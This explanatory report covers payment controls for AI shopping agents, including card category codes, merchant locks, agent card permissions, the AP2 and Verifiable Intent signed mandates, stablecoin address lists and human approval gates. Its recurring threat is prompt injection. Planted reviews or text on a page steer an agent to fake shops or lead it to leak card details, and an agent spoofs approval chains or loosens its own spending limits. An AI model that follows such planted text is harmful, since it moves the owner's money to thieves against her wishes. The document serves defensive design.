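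A rule that allows airlines has to cover more than one merchant category code. Mattt Zmuda, an engineer at Increase, explains in *Seeing like a network* that large carriers have their own codes, such as 3000 for United and 3001 for American, while smaller ones share 4511. A rule that allows only 4511 would refuse a purchase from United.

The codes are coarse because card networks designed them in the 1970s to set the fees that merchants pay. Each merchant gets the code for its main business. The codes "classify the entity, not the basket", as Zmuda puts it, so a superstore that sells tires, milk and life insurance has one code for all of it. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* puts perfume distributors under "Business Services (Not Elsewhere Classified)". A firm that allowed that category so its assistant could order printing would also allow purchases from perfume distributors.

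Some merchants also have the wrong code. Companies that run delivery fleets often give drivers cards that work only at fuel pumps. When electric vans arrived, charging stations had no code of their own and some acquirers filed them under utilities, so the drivers' cards declined legitimate payments. The networks later created a code for charging, 5552, but it spread slowly because the acquirer has to reclassify each merchant, someone often has to update the payment terminal, and the station's owner gains nothing from the change. Zmuda does not say how often codes are wrong. He recommends treating the code as "a strong hint rather than a verdict" and logging it with every decision, so that a miscoded merchant shows up as a pattern of refusals.

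American health-benefit cards ran into the same problem long before agents. They hold untaxed money for medical costs, and a category code works well enough at a doctor's office but not in a supermarket, which sells both bandages and beer. US tax rules came to allow the cards in general stores whose tills check each item against a list of eligible products and charge the card only for those. An online shop could do the same for an agent's card. However, PYMNTS's *Lithic Says Everything Payments Assumes About Shopping Is About to Break*, based on an interview with an executive at the card issuer Lithic, reports that merchants may resist sharing item details unless doing so gets more sales approved or lowers their fraud losses or liability.

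Category blocks can also be too strict for a whole group of customers. Ramp, whose software manages business spending, blocks some categories for every agent purchase. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists pharmacies, digital games and "Computer Network / Information Services" among them. The joinery firm's assistant couldn't use a Ramp card to restock the workshop's first-aid box at a pharmacy, even if the owner wanted it to.

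Stripe lets a firm set a spending limit for particular categories, but each limit counts only spending in its own categories and doesn't block purchases in others. A card with a $100 limit on hotels and no category list could still be used to pay a jeweler $400. If the firm sets no limit at all, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day.

These controls also don't cover the firm's largest payments, the bank transfers to timber merchants. Zmuda points out that direct transfers between accounts bypass the card networks and carry no category code. The newer message standard for transfers, ISO 20022, instead has a field for the payment's purpose, with codes such as `ENRG` for energy. This is weaker evidence than a merchant's category code because the paying side fills it in, so an agent following an injected instruction could enter any purpose.

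### A lock to one merchant

If the firm knows where it wants to buy the hinges, it can restrict the card to that ironmonger. A merchant lock would also have stopped the booking at the wrong hotel. Stripe's setting for permitting or blocking individual merchants is in private preview, available only to customers who ask for it. Other customers have to write their own check and run it in the webhook.

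Stripe's sample request shows how this might work. The firm has attached a note to the card, `allowed_merchant: supplier_acme`, and Stripe returns it with each request. The note has no effect on its own. If the firm forgets to write the comparison, or never registers a webhook, the card works at any merchant that the category settings allow. A version for the firm's orders might look like this:

```
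on authorization request r:
    order = orders.find(r.card.metadata["order_id"])

    if order is missing:                               decline
    if r.merchant_id not in order.merchant_ids:        decline
    if r.approved_so_far + r.new_amount > order.limit: decline

    approve
```

The third test adds up the amounts because a merchant may request money more than once for the same purchase. In Stripe's example, a hotel reserves $100 at booking and later requests another $20 for room service. The $20 looks harmless on its own, but if the order was for a $100 room, it takes the total over the limit. The firm can then refuse the extra $20 while the original approval stands.

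The second test compares an identifier because names are unreliable. A sample request from Increase gives the name as "SAFEWAY STORE 0021", so an exact match would refuse another Safeway branch, while a looser match would admit unrelated merchants, as it does with email domains. The request also includes a merchant identifier. One business can have several identifiers, and Ramp tells customers who restrict a card by merchant to select every relevant entry. Visa sells a service that looks up identifiers for suppliers it has verified. A small firm could instead make one purchase by hand and copy the identifier from the record.

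A lock to one merchant can also admit many sellers. If the assistant buys hinges from a seller on an online marketplace that takes the payment itself, the request contains the marketplace's name, and a lock to that name allows purchases from all its sellers. The same can happen with small shops that take cards through an intermediary. This is the same problem as with file hosting. An intermediary can also cause needless refusals, because its identifier is not the one the firm recorded for the shop. Stripe's documentation on real-time authorizations describes a feature, then in private testing, that adds the third parties involved in a purchase to the request. This might help the firm's code tell these cases apart.

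The protection a merchant lock gives also depends on who picks the merchant. Ramp's *Agent cards* describes a procedure in which the agent chooses a fund (a budget with its own rules), names a merchant, and generates card details that work only at that merchant, up to a set amount. If planted text has sent the agent to a fake ironmonger, the agent can ask for a card locked to that shop, and the lock won't stop the purchase. Only the fund's rules could stop it, because Ramp's *Payments* says that the agent must follow each fund's merchant rules, spending limit and approvals. A firm that leaves the fund open to all merchants therefore has no merchant allowlist, even though each card is locked to one merchant.

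A merchant lock is useful against theft of the card number even if the agent chooses the lock, because a thief can do little with a number that works at only one merchant. An agent that types a card number into a web page has that number in its context, where an injected instruction could get the agent to send it to someone else. Mercury, which provides business bank accounts, warns in *Agent cards* that once an agent has retrieved the card details, the safety of those details depends on the agent and its AI provider.

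### Single-use cards

A firm using single-use cards creates a new card for each purchase, and the issuer cancels it afterwards. This limits the number of charges but not which merchant can charge the card. Without a merchant lock or a category list, planted text could still direct the purchase to the attacker, so single-use cards work best with the other controls.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a use. Many merchants first request a dollar or less to test whether a card is valid and never collect the money. If that used up the card, the real purchase would fail. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* gives these rules for a card with one permitted payment:

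| Event | Effect on the card |
|---|---|
| Stripe declines a $25 request because the account is short of money | None; the card remains usable |
| The merchant requests $1 as a test and never collects it | Stripe approves it, and the card remains usable |
| The merchant requests a second $1 test | Stripe declines it, and the card remains usable |
| Stripe approves a $15 purchase | Stripe cancels the card |
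| The merchant collects money without asking first | Stripe pays it and cancels the card |

A merchant that runs two tests and won't proceed until both succeed can't take payment from such a card. A shop that splits an order into two parcels and requests payment for each probably can't either, because the second request comes after Stripe has cancelled the card. Spendesk, which issues single-use cards to companies' employees, lists both split charges and test requests among the problems customers report. Its cards hold a budget for one purchase, so a test request can leave too little for the real one. Spendesk advises asking for a slightly larger budget next time, which gives the merchant a little room to overcharge.

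Stripe's *Issuing for your business* limits its standard programme to 25 new cards a week, $5,000 a week in total and $500 per card per day, and customers have to contact Stripe to raise these limits. The joinery firm would rarely buy more than 25 things a week by card, but a $620 flight to the trade fair would exceed the daily per-card limit.

### When the final charge is different

All these checks run at authorization, not at capture, when the merchant takes the money. According to Stripe's documentation, spending controls, real-time checks and the card's status don't apply at capture, and captures on approved authorizations always succeed. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies can capture up to 31 days after authorization, so freezing the card the day after a hotel booking doesn't stop the hotel from collecting.

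The amount charged can also differ from the amount authorized. Stripe mentions a restaurant that adds a tip and a supplier that ships part of an order but charges for all of it. The firm can refuse a hotel's request for another $20 for room service, but not a fee the hotel adds to the final bill. Merchants can also "force post" a charge, which means collecting money without authorization. Card network rules require the issuer to pay it, so even a cancelled single-use card can be charged twice.

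The firm can compare the authorized amount with the final charge and dispute the difference. In Stripe's example, a merchant is authorized to charge $75 but collects $92, and the agent files a dispute for $17. Stripe sends nothing to the card network until the customer also submits the dispute, and an unsubmitted dispute expires 110 days after the charge clears. An agent can check charges and file disputes well because it needs only the order, the authorization and the final charge. But the firm shouldn't rely on the agent that made a purchase to report problems with it, because text planted on the merchant's site may have misled that agent.

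A monthly limit can also fail because Stripe calculates running totals on a best-effort basis, and they can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds. A person rarely makes several card purchases in that time, but an agent could, and together the purchases might exceed the limit before the total caught up. A limit on each charge doesn't depend on the running total, so the firm should set both.

### What the agent may change

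A spending limit does little if the agent can raise it or create a second card without one. The three companies differ in who they allow to raise limits and create cards.

| | Stripe Issuing | Mercury agent cards | Ramp agent cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent create cards? | Yes, if its access includes the methods for creating them | Not agent cards. It can create ordinary virtual cards but can't retrieve their numbers | Yes, one for each purchase, backed by the connected user's funds |
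| Can it raise a limit? | Yes, if its access includes updating cards | No; only a person can, in the app | It sets the amount for each card, but the fund's limit still applies |
| Which merchants can the card pay? | The firm chooses categories and countries, and can check merchants in its own code | Any online merchant that accepts Mastercard | One merchant per card, within the fund's merchant rules |

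Mercury's arrangement is the simplest to reason about. A person creates the card and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can read the number and spend, but it can't raise the limit or unfreeze the card, and customers can't turn these protections off. Mercury says the most a firm can lose is the total of the limits on its agent cards, though a merchant that adds to the final bill can presumably push a charge past a limit here too. Within the limit, the agent can pay almost anyone. Mercury's setup has no step for choosing merchants or categories. The company says it plans more granular controls. The joinery firm might accept this for a card with a £200 monthly limit, but not for the account that pays for timber.

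On Stripe, an agent's control over its card depends on the key the firm gives it. An agent with a full-access key can create cards, change their permitted categories and reactivate a frozen card. Stripe also suggests having agents watch spending and adjust a card's limit as spending approaches the budget. The same kind of request can raise or lower a limit, so a firm that lets its agent tighten the card has probably let it loosen the card too. Agents can also reach Stripe through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes special agent keys, which the firm limits to the permissions the agent needs, and says that the MCP server will stop accepting full-access keys in December 2026. It makes sense to keep the permission to create and update cards on the firm's server and give the agent only the finished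 card.

Ramp's agents act with the permissions of whoever connected them. According to Ramp's documentation, an agent can generate card details only against funds available to that user, and the details expire after the first authorization or after 12 hours. When an employee wants a higher limit or different merchant restrictions, a manager or administrator has to approve the change, according to Ramp's *Requesting a change to or editing your cards or funds*. This approval requirement protects the firm if the assistant acts for a junior employee. If the owner connects the assistant under her own login, it can use every fund she can, and perhaps approve changes as well. She could avoid this by connecting it as a user whose only fund is for workshop supplies.

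Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* says the product is in early access and claims that an intercepted card token is useless to a thief. That is plausible for a token that works once at one merchant, but the claim comes from Ramp's own marketing and concerns stolen credentials. It doesn't address attackers misleading the agent.

Another way to split control is to have the agent request each card and a person approve the request. Stripe's Link, a digital wallet for consumers, does this. According to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent describes the purchase and the user approves it in the app before the agent gets a one-time card, which Link can restrict by merchant, amount and currency. If the card is locked to a merchant, the user has had a chance to check that merchant. Link plans to let users set limits within which agents can buy without asking, and those cards would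 again be locked to whichever merchant the agent named.

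## Signed lists of permitted payees in agent payment protocols

Card controls let the joinery firm restrict its own card, but they don't show a shop or card issuer what the owner permitted. This matters most when she is away. Suppose she asks the assistant to buy a set of hinges once the price drops below £200, then leaves for a week. If she later denies having asked for them, the ironmonger has only an order from a piece of software and can't prove that she did, and the issuer has little more than a merchant, a category code and an amount. In an ordinary online purchase, they could all rely on her having clicked "buy".

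The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, replaces the user's click to buy with mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy, from whom and for how much. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. Other companies therefore check the purchase against the mandate, and they must use ordinary code for this, not a language model.

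### From the owner's signature to the payment

AP2 gives each participant a role, though one company can play several.

| Role | In the hinge purchase | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The firm's assistant | Finds the goods and drafts the mandates |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen in the owner's wallet or banking app | Shows her the mandates and gets her consent; it can't be run by a language model |
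| Credential provider | The digital wallet that holds the card | Checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment token, which stands in for the card |
| Merchant | The ironmonger | Checks the checkout mandate before completing the order |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that takes the ironmonger's card payments | Checks that the token belongs to this order |

The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed form, which authorizes one particular purchase. If the owner is away, the purchase goes like this:

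1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both include the assistant's public key, which others can use to verify its signature.
2. The trusted surface shows them to the owner. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
3. Days later, the assistant fills a basket, and the ironmonger returns a signed checkout listing the goods and the price.
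4. The assistant writes a closed mandate of each type for this basket and signs both with its own key.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the purchase against the owner's limits and returns a token. The card network may check them too.
6. It sends the token and the two checkout mandates to the ironmonger, which makes its own checks and asks its processor to take the payment.
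7. The ironmonger and the processor return signed receipts.

If the owner is present, she signs the closed mandates herself after seeing the final basket. Her signature approves the actual payee, so she doesn't need a list.

The documents are linked by hashes, which are short codes computed from a document that change if the document changes. Each closed mandate contains the hash of its open mandate. The assistant must sign the closed mandate with the key named in the open one, so a thief who copies an open mandate can't use it. Both closed mandates also contain the hash of the ironmonger's signed checkout, so the payment authorization is valid only for that basket. The open payment mandate contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, so an attacker can't combine the limits of two different errands.

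### The rules for merchants and payees

The owner's open mandates might contain these limits, simplified here from AP2's format:

```
open checkout mandate
    checkout.allowed_merchants = [Hartley Ironmongery, Dale Fixings]
    checkout.line_items        = 1 x hinge set HS-40

open payment mandate
    payment.allowed_payees     = [Hartley Ironmongery, Dale Fixings]
    payment.amount_range       = 0 to 20000 pence
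    payment.reference          = hash of the open checkout mandate
```

The two lists have separate rules because different companies check them. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires the merchant to be among the entries that the agent has revealed from `allowed_merchants`. The agent may hide the other entries, but if it reveals none, the constraint is invalid and the purchase fails.

The rule about an empty set prevents the common mistake of treating an empty allowlist as no restriction, as AgentMail and some other software do. If AP2's checkers did the same, a misled agent could get around the list by hiding every entry.

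AP2's *Payment Mandate* page requires the payee in the closed mandate to be in the `allowed_payees` list. It doesn't separately address a list with no entries revealed. A credential provider that receives no entries can't find the payee among them, so it should refuse, but developers would be less likely to get this wrong if both rules used the same words.

Suppose the assistant finds the hinges at Hartley for £184. It also reads a planted review recommending Brightfix, a shop the owner has never heard of, which offers the same set for £120. The table shows how AP2 treats each purchase, in the order the checks run.

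| Check | Who runs it | Hartley, £184 | Brightfix, £120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed payment mandate matches the open one and has the assistant's signature | Credential provider | Passes | Passes |
| The payee is on the list | Credential provider | Passes | Fails, so the provider releases no token |
| The amount is no more than £200 | Credential provider | Passes | Passes |
| The hash matches the merchant's latest signed checkout | Merchant | Passes | Not reached |
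| The merchant is on the list | Merchant | Passes | Not reached |
| The basket contains one hinge set and nothing else | Merchant | Passes | Not reached |
| The token belongs to this checkout | Payment processor | Passes | Not reached |

An order from Brightfix fails even though it is cheaper. A Hartley order that included a £5 can of oil would also fail, because AP2's rule for line items requires the quantities in the basket to match the mandate exactly. Category codes and merchant locks can't enforce such a rule, since the issuer usually doesn't learn what is in the basket.

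The owner needs both lists. If she set only the merchant list, Brightfix itself would have to check whether it was on the list, and a fraudulent shop would have no reason to refuse the sale. The shop's processor checks that the token and the checkout belong together, but AP2 doesn't require it to check the merchant list. The signed documents would show that the owner hadn't permitted the shop, which would be good evidence in a dispute, but the money would already have left her account. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which explains how AP2 fits into the Universal Commerce Protocol for online checkouts, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. A firm that wants to limit where its money goes should therefore start with the payee list.

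The payee list also depends on the payment token being able to pay only the named payee. The credential provider checks the payee that the assistant wrote in the closed mandate, but a misled assistant could write "Hartley" there and take the token to Brightfix. The provider might not notice, because it gets only a hash of the checkout, which doesn't reveal the shop's name. AP2 makes the credential provider responsible for restricting the token appropriately but leaves the method to the payment system, so a firm should ask its wallet provider whether the token is locked to the payee.

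### How a shop can check a list it can't read

The owner may not want Hartley to know that she also buys from Dale Fixings. AP2 handles this with selective disclosure. The signed list contains a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself:

```
disclosure = encode([random_salt, {"id": "m-17", "name": "Hartley Ironmongery"}])
signed list contains SHA-256(disclosure)
```

The salt is a random string that the software adds before hashing. To show that Hartley is on the list, the assistant sends Hartley the disclosure for its entry. Hartley hashes the disclosure and finds the result in the signed list, which confirms that the owner approved the entry. Hartley can see that there is another hash but not which business it represents. Without the salt, Hartley could hash its competitors' names until one matched. The signing software may also add decoy hashes so that Hartley can't count the real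 entries.

The agent can hide a list's entries but not its existence, because AP2 doesn't let it hide the constraint's type. Separating the two mandates also helps hide the budget. The £200 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the processor, so Hartley shouldn't learn that it could charge £199. A shop that processes its own payments might see the limit, though.

### When there is no list

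AP2 doesn't require any constraint on merchants. A checker must reject a mandate that contains a constraint the checker doesn't recognize, but a mandate with no merchant list allows any merchant. The earlier version worked the same way. In a third-party Rust implementation documented on Docs.rs, leaving out the merchants means "any merchant".

This default suits some purchases. One AP2 example is an instruction to buy certain shoes when the price falls below $100, and a shopper may not care who sells them. But the default leaves much less protection against a fake shop. The line-item rule compares product identifiers, and a fake shop writes its own checkout, so it can copy the identifier of the genuine shoes. According to AP2's documentation, the constraints strictly limit the damage even if planted text gets the agent to make a poor choice. Without a merchant list, though, anyone could collect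 up to the maximum amount. A short expiry helps a little, and the documentation recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. Its example, a $199 pair of sneakers under a $200 limit, uses mandates that last an hour.

A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the constraints can also refuse to proceed without the user. It returns an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the user can then approve the final basket directly. This safeguard depends on the merchant's honesty, because a dishonest merchant won't return the error when an order is vague.

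### Who vouches for an entry

Suppose the planted review reaches the assistant before the owner signs anything. The assistant drafts the mandate, so it can list "Hartley Ironmongery" with a thief's website, `hartley-ironmongery.example`. The owner sees a familiar name on the approval screen and signs. Her signature proves only that she approved the entry, but every later check passes because the purchase matches what she signed.

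AP2's merchant entry contains an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. Its entry for a payment initiation service, a company that starts bank transfers for a user, includes a domain name tied to a certificate under European Union rules, but the merchant entry has no equivalent. The rule requires the merchant to be "present" in the list but doesn't specify which fields must match. AP2's own sample lists omit the identifier, which another table on the same page marks as required. A checker that compared only names would let through any business with the same name as a listed merchant.

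The signature on the checkout doesn't settle this either, since it shows only that the holder of a certain key made the offer. Someone still has to confirm that the key belongs to the real Hartley. IETF's *AGTP-MERCHANT* (2026), an individual's proposal for a different agent protocol, adds this check. If it fails, the agent gets a "Counterparty Unverified" response. The proposal is a draft, not an adopted standard, but it covers a step that AP2 leaves to other parts of the system.

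AP2 allows an owner's list of permitted payees to be signed in two ways. Her wallet can sign with a key that an outside issuer has vouched for, or the company that provides the agent can sign on her behalf after obtaining her consent through its own approval screen. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but it requires the merchant and the wallet to trust every company that signs this way. If a company's agent could reach the signing key, the agent could approve its own list. AP2 prohibits this, but the credential provider could not detect a violation from the mandate.

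The joinery firm should build the list from its own supplier ledger. The owner should select Hartley from entries that the assistant can't edit, and the approval screen should show Hartley's website as well as its name.

### Using a mandate twice

A misled agent could also try to use the same open mandate several times, since each purchase might individually be within the limits. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a mandate again until it gets a signed receipt rejecting the previous attempt, and requires code outside the model to protect those receipts. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. This protection therefore depends partly on the agent provider's software, while the payee check happens outside it.

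A mandate can permit monthly payments up to a total budget, but whoever checks it then needs a record of all the earlier payments. If the assistant uses two wallets, neither has a record of the total. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, has proposed a shared service that could maintain a mandate's status for recurring purchases and cumulative limits, giving participants a common record, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. The service could also let wallets check whether the owner has cancelled a list she signed earlier.

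### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard published a related format it had developed with Google. The draft's introduction, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes a chain of three signed layers for purchases made while the user is away.

| Layer | Who signs it | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider, such as the company behind a wallet | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
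| 2 | The user's device | Limits on the purchase, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment details for the network, and the final checkout for the merchant, in separate documents | About five minutes |

Each layer names the key that must sign the next one. A network that trusts the credential provider can follow the chain from the agent's payment back to the cardholder's device. The two documents in layer 3 contain the same hash of the checkout, which links them as in AP2. If the user is present, she signs the final details herself, so layer 3 isn't needed.

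The first layer connects the signing key to a particular cardholder, which a signature alone doesn't do. It identifies the buyer but not the seller. Mastercard's example is an instruction to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. The format lets software check the amount, merchant and payee at the time of purchase, but details such as brand, colour and size are only informational, so an agent could buy the wrong racket from Tennis Warehouse and still pass.

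A list can be out of date by the time the agent uses it, particularly if it lasts 30 days. The approved shop might have changed hands or lost control of its website. *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) points out that the existing constraints describe the transaction but not the conditions around it, such as whether the venue is open, and proposes constraints for those conditions. A check on whether a merchant is still in good standing might fit the same approach, but someone would have to supply the information.

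Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as the layer that defines a user's permission and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Google and Mastercard have contributed both to the alliance, an industry group for secure sign-in standards, which is continuing the standards work. Neither format specifies who pays when something goes wrong. AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but leaves the procedure to others, and Mastercard's draft of Verifiable Intent also excludes dispute resolution.

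Mastercard has begun to use its Verifiable Intent format. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, said the company would build it into Agent Pay, its programme for purchases by agents, within months. In September, Mastercard's announcement of Agent Connect, which links agents to merchants' catalogues and checkouts, described Agent Pay as using Verifiable Intent. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports one live purchase, in which an agent bought a cup of coffee following instructions the consumer had recorded in advance. The purchase shows that the parts can work together, but it doesn't test whether the limits hold, because the agent didn't try to exceed them.

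### Agent Pay for Machines

In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, for businesses whose agents buy online services from other software, sometimes for fractions of a cent. A person can't approve each of these payments, so the business sets authorization rules and spending limits in advance, and software enforces them. Each agent also gets a credential. More than 30 companies, including Stripe, Coinbase and Cloudflare, are among the first to use or support it.

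Mastercard's product page *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. An agent finds providers of photographs, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan by setting a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain records the authorization. The agent then pays with digital vouchers, which the providers add up and submit for settlement.

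In this example, the agent picks the payees. Mastercard refers to "trusted" providers and verified participants, and its network issues the credentials that establish that trust. Requiring network membership would keep out some fraudsters, but it would allow many more payees than a list the coffee shop wrote for itself. The product page describes a spending limit in detail but doesn't describe a list of permitted payees. A business could perhaps create one with the authorization rules. Without such a list, planted text could direct the whole budget to a verified provider that the owner didn't want.

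The first reported test was in Singapore with Antom, the merchant payments business of Ant International. The Paypers reported that Antom enabled an agent to buy digital services within limits set by a business, using the service's credentials, policy controls and payment authorization. The report on the completed pilot doesn't say how many purchases, refusals or attempted attacks there were. It is evidence that a permitted payment goes through, but not that the controls block other payments, which is harder to establish.

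### Address lists for stablecoin wallets

Agent Pay for Machines can also draw on a wallet of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The agent sends them to an address, a long string of characters, with no acquirer or category code involved. The sender has no card issuer to ask for the money back, so a payee list is more important here than on a card, where the firm can still dispute a charge.

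The check is an exact comparison of addresses. The company that holds the wallet's key can enforce the list by refusing to sign transfers to unlisted addresses. Alternatively, a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) can hold the money and enforce the list. With a contract, stealing the agent's key isn't enough to pay an unlisted address, unless that key can also change the list.

The software must look for the recipient in the right place. On many blockchains, a stablecoin payment is technically a message to the token's own contract, with the recipient inside it:

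```
to:    the stablecoin's contract
call:  transfer(recipient = 0x91...c4, amount = 184)
```

Every payment has the same contract in its `to` field, so if the firm lists that contract and checks only `to`, the agent can pay anyone. The `approve` call moves no money but lets a second address withdraw tokens later, so that address is a counterparty too.

A wallet address has no name that a person could recognize, and a thief can create one whose first and last characters match a supplier's. The owner should get the address directly from the supplier and check every character. AP2 supports stablecoin payments through x402, a crypto payment protocol, so a signed payee list can cover them. But AP2's merchant entry has no separate field for a wallet address, so some trusted party has to link the approved merchant to the address that receives the money.

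### Visa inside ChatGPT

The same day Mastercard announced its service for machines, Visa announced that ChatGPT could shop and pay with users' Visa cards. An agent can potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa, according to *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Earlier versions of the idea worked with one retailer or a small group of enrolled merchants. Instant Checkout, which OpenAI retired in March, reached only select merchants, many of which objected to its 4% fee on each sale.

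Those narrow schemes had a merchant allowlist as a side effect. An agent that could buy only from enrolled shops couldn't pay a shop a thief had just set up, unless the thief managed to enrol. Opening the system to any Visa merchant removes that protection unless someone deliberately adds a list. Visa says its safeguards include approved merchants, spending limits and required approval steps. The report doesn't explain who chooses the approved merchants, whether a list applies by default, or how Visa matches a shop to an entry. If Visa uses merchant identifiers, it will have the same difficulties as card locks with marketplaces and businesses that have several identifiers.

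Visa's European programme is still limited to participating merchants. The Paypers reports live purchases by agents at shops including lastminute.com and Frasers, with more than 30 European card issuers taking part. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Directory help merchants there recognize verified agents and decide which ones to deal with, but they don't help an agent recognize a fake shop. All the purchases also used Visa's payment passkeys, which link each transaction to a verified user and a specific instruction.

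Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said the company would handle disputes as it usually does, by checking whether the consumer intended the purchase and the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a harder case, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". One example would be a planted instruction that sends the agent to the wrong shop. Visa is changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases. For now, it expects that most purchases will include a notification asking the consumer to approve the payment.

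## Approval gates for new recipients

Sooner or later an allowlist blocks a counterparty that is new and legitimate, such as the glazier whose first bill has just reached the joinery firm. An approval gate holds the action until a person, or a reviewer acting for that person, accepts it. At the firm, the sequence might go like this:

1. The assistant writes a call to pay £300 to the account in the glazier's bill.
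2. The gate doesn't find the account on the list. It saves the call exactly as the assistant wrote it and tells the assistant that the payment is waiting, so that the assistant gets on with other work and doesn't look for another way to pay.
3. The gate shows the saved call to the owner in an app that the assistant can't control.
4. She answers, and the gate confirms that the answer came from her login.
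5. The gate checks the saved call against the firm's spending limits again and runs it.
6. If nobody answers within two days, the gate discards the call.

In step 5, the gate runs the saved call. If the assistant wrote the payment again, the new call might differ from the one the owner accepted.

Zhao and colleagues gave OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, a gate that could allow, block or hold each tool call. Together with a filter on incoming text, the gate intercepted every test attack that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-5.3-Codex. In ordinary work, it interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls. If those interruptions were spread evenly, a job of 20 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one. The researchers built the defence for their own tests and warn against treating the result as a general claim about safety.

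### What each answer does to the list

| The owner's answer | This payment | Change to the list | The next payment to the same account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Goes out | None | The gate asks again |
| For this task | Goes out | A temporary entry, which the gate deletes when the task ends | Passes during this task; after that, the gate asks again |
| Always | Goes out | A permanent entry (a standing approval) | Passes, within the firm's spending limits |
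| Never | Refused | An entry on a blocklist | Refused without a question |

The approval screen also needs a "no" option that refuses this payment and changes nothing else. Without it, an owner who is unsure must either pay the recipient or ban them.

An approval "for this task" needs a definite end. If the software treats a whole conversation as one task, the temporary allowlist entry lasts as long as the chat window stays open, which can be weeks. For a bill payment, the gate could instead delete the entry once the assistant has paid, or at midnight if that comes first.

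The scope of "always" matters most, because this answer adds to the allowlist. If the software saves only the name of the payment tool, an owner who meant to approve payments to one account has approved payments to everyone. Similarly, if it saves only the domain of an email address, she has approved emails to everyone at that domain. The entry should therefore record the tool and the full account or address, and preferably a maximum amount and an expiry date. The gate, not the assistant, has to write the entry.

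Where "always" and "never" conflict, "never" should win. The firm might list everyone at `northlight.example` and later block one person there after a dispute.

### What the approver needs to see

A request for the glazier's payment might look like this:

```
PAYMENT TO A NEW ACCOUNT

Pay to:          Clearview Glazing  (name taken from the bill)
Account:         00-00-00  12345678
Found in:        bill-0417.pdf, emailed by accounts@clearview.example
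Amount:          £300.00
Reference:       Invoice 0417
Known payees:    no earlier payment to this account
                 no payee with a similar name
You asked:       "Pay the glazier's bill", today, 9:12
```

The account number appears in full because a thief may be able to get one that ends in the same four digits as a supplier's. The request also shows where the account number came from, because one found only in an emailed bill is much less reliable than one the owner typed herself. For an email, the request would show each recipient's full address instead of a display name, with groups expanded, along with the whole message and its attachments.

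Software can compare a new address with known contacts better than a person can. A few lines of code can report that the look-alike domain `north1ight.example` differs from Petra's by one character.

The gate must take these facts from the saved call and the firm's own records. If the assistant wrote the description, planted text that got it to attempt a payment could also get it to describe that payment as the monthly timber bill, and the owner would approve it without seeing the real details. The assistant's reason for paying can still be useful, so the screen can show it in a separate, labelled box. AP2 similarly bars language models from running its approval screen.

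Strangers still write some of the text on the approval screen, including the payee's name and the reference. A reference could be long enough to push the account number off a phone's display, or it could contain the words "approved by head office". The gate should therefore shorten these fields and show them as plain text. Zhao and colleagues tested approval-chain spoofing, which invents a trail of reviews to make an unauthorized action look already approved. Only the gate's own record of answers should count as approval.

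The gate also has to verify who answered. In the same tests, instructions that an unverified participant posted in a group chat succeeded with all five models. A gate that accepted "yes, go ahead" from anyone in a shared channel would have the same weakness.

### Tying the approval to one action

The owner approves a particular call, so the software has to detect any change to it. When it shows the request, it can compute a hash of the tool, the recipients, the amount, the message and the contents of any attachments. It then recomputes the hash just before running the call and asks the owner again if the two differ. For most online payments in the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 requires something similar, called dynamic linking. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment becomes invalid if either changes.

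A purchase can be within the spending limit and still fall outside what was approved. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent then finds a cheaper quote from another seller, the approval doesn't cover buying there.

Approving a tool by name is unreliable because the tool's effects can change while its name stays the same. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from the company Ond Holdings, describes a support workflow that issues a refund and sends a notification, and later gains a data export through a configuration update. In the paper's worked example, the workflow refunds $73, which is under the current $80 limit, and notifies an internal helpdesk. The table shows how later changes affect the approval.

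| Change after the approval | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The dashboard gets a new colour theme | Keep the approval, but still check the budget and current permissions |
| The refund falls to $50 | Work out the effects again; proceed only if the original permission covers smaller refunds |
| The notification now goes to an outside address | Refuse the notification, or the whole workflow |
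| The limit on refunds falls to $40 | Refuse, although the refund itself hasn't changed |
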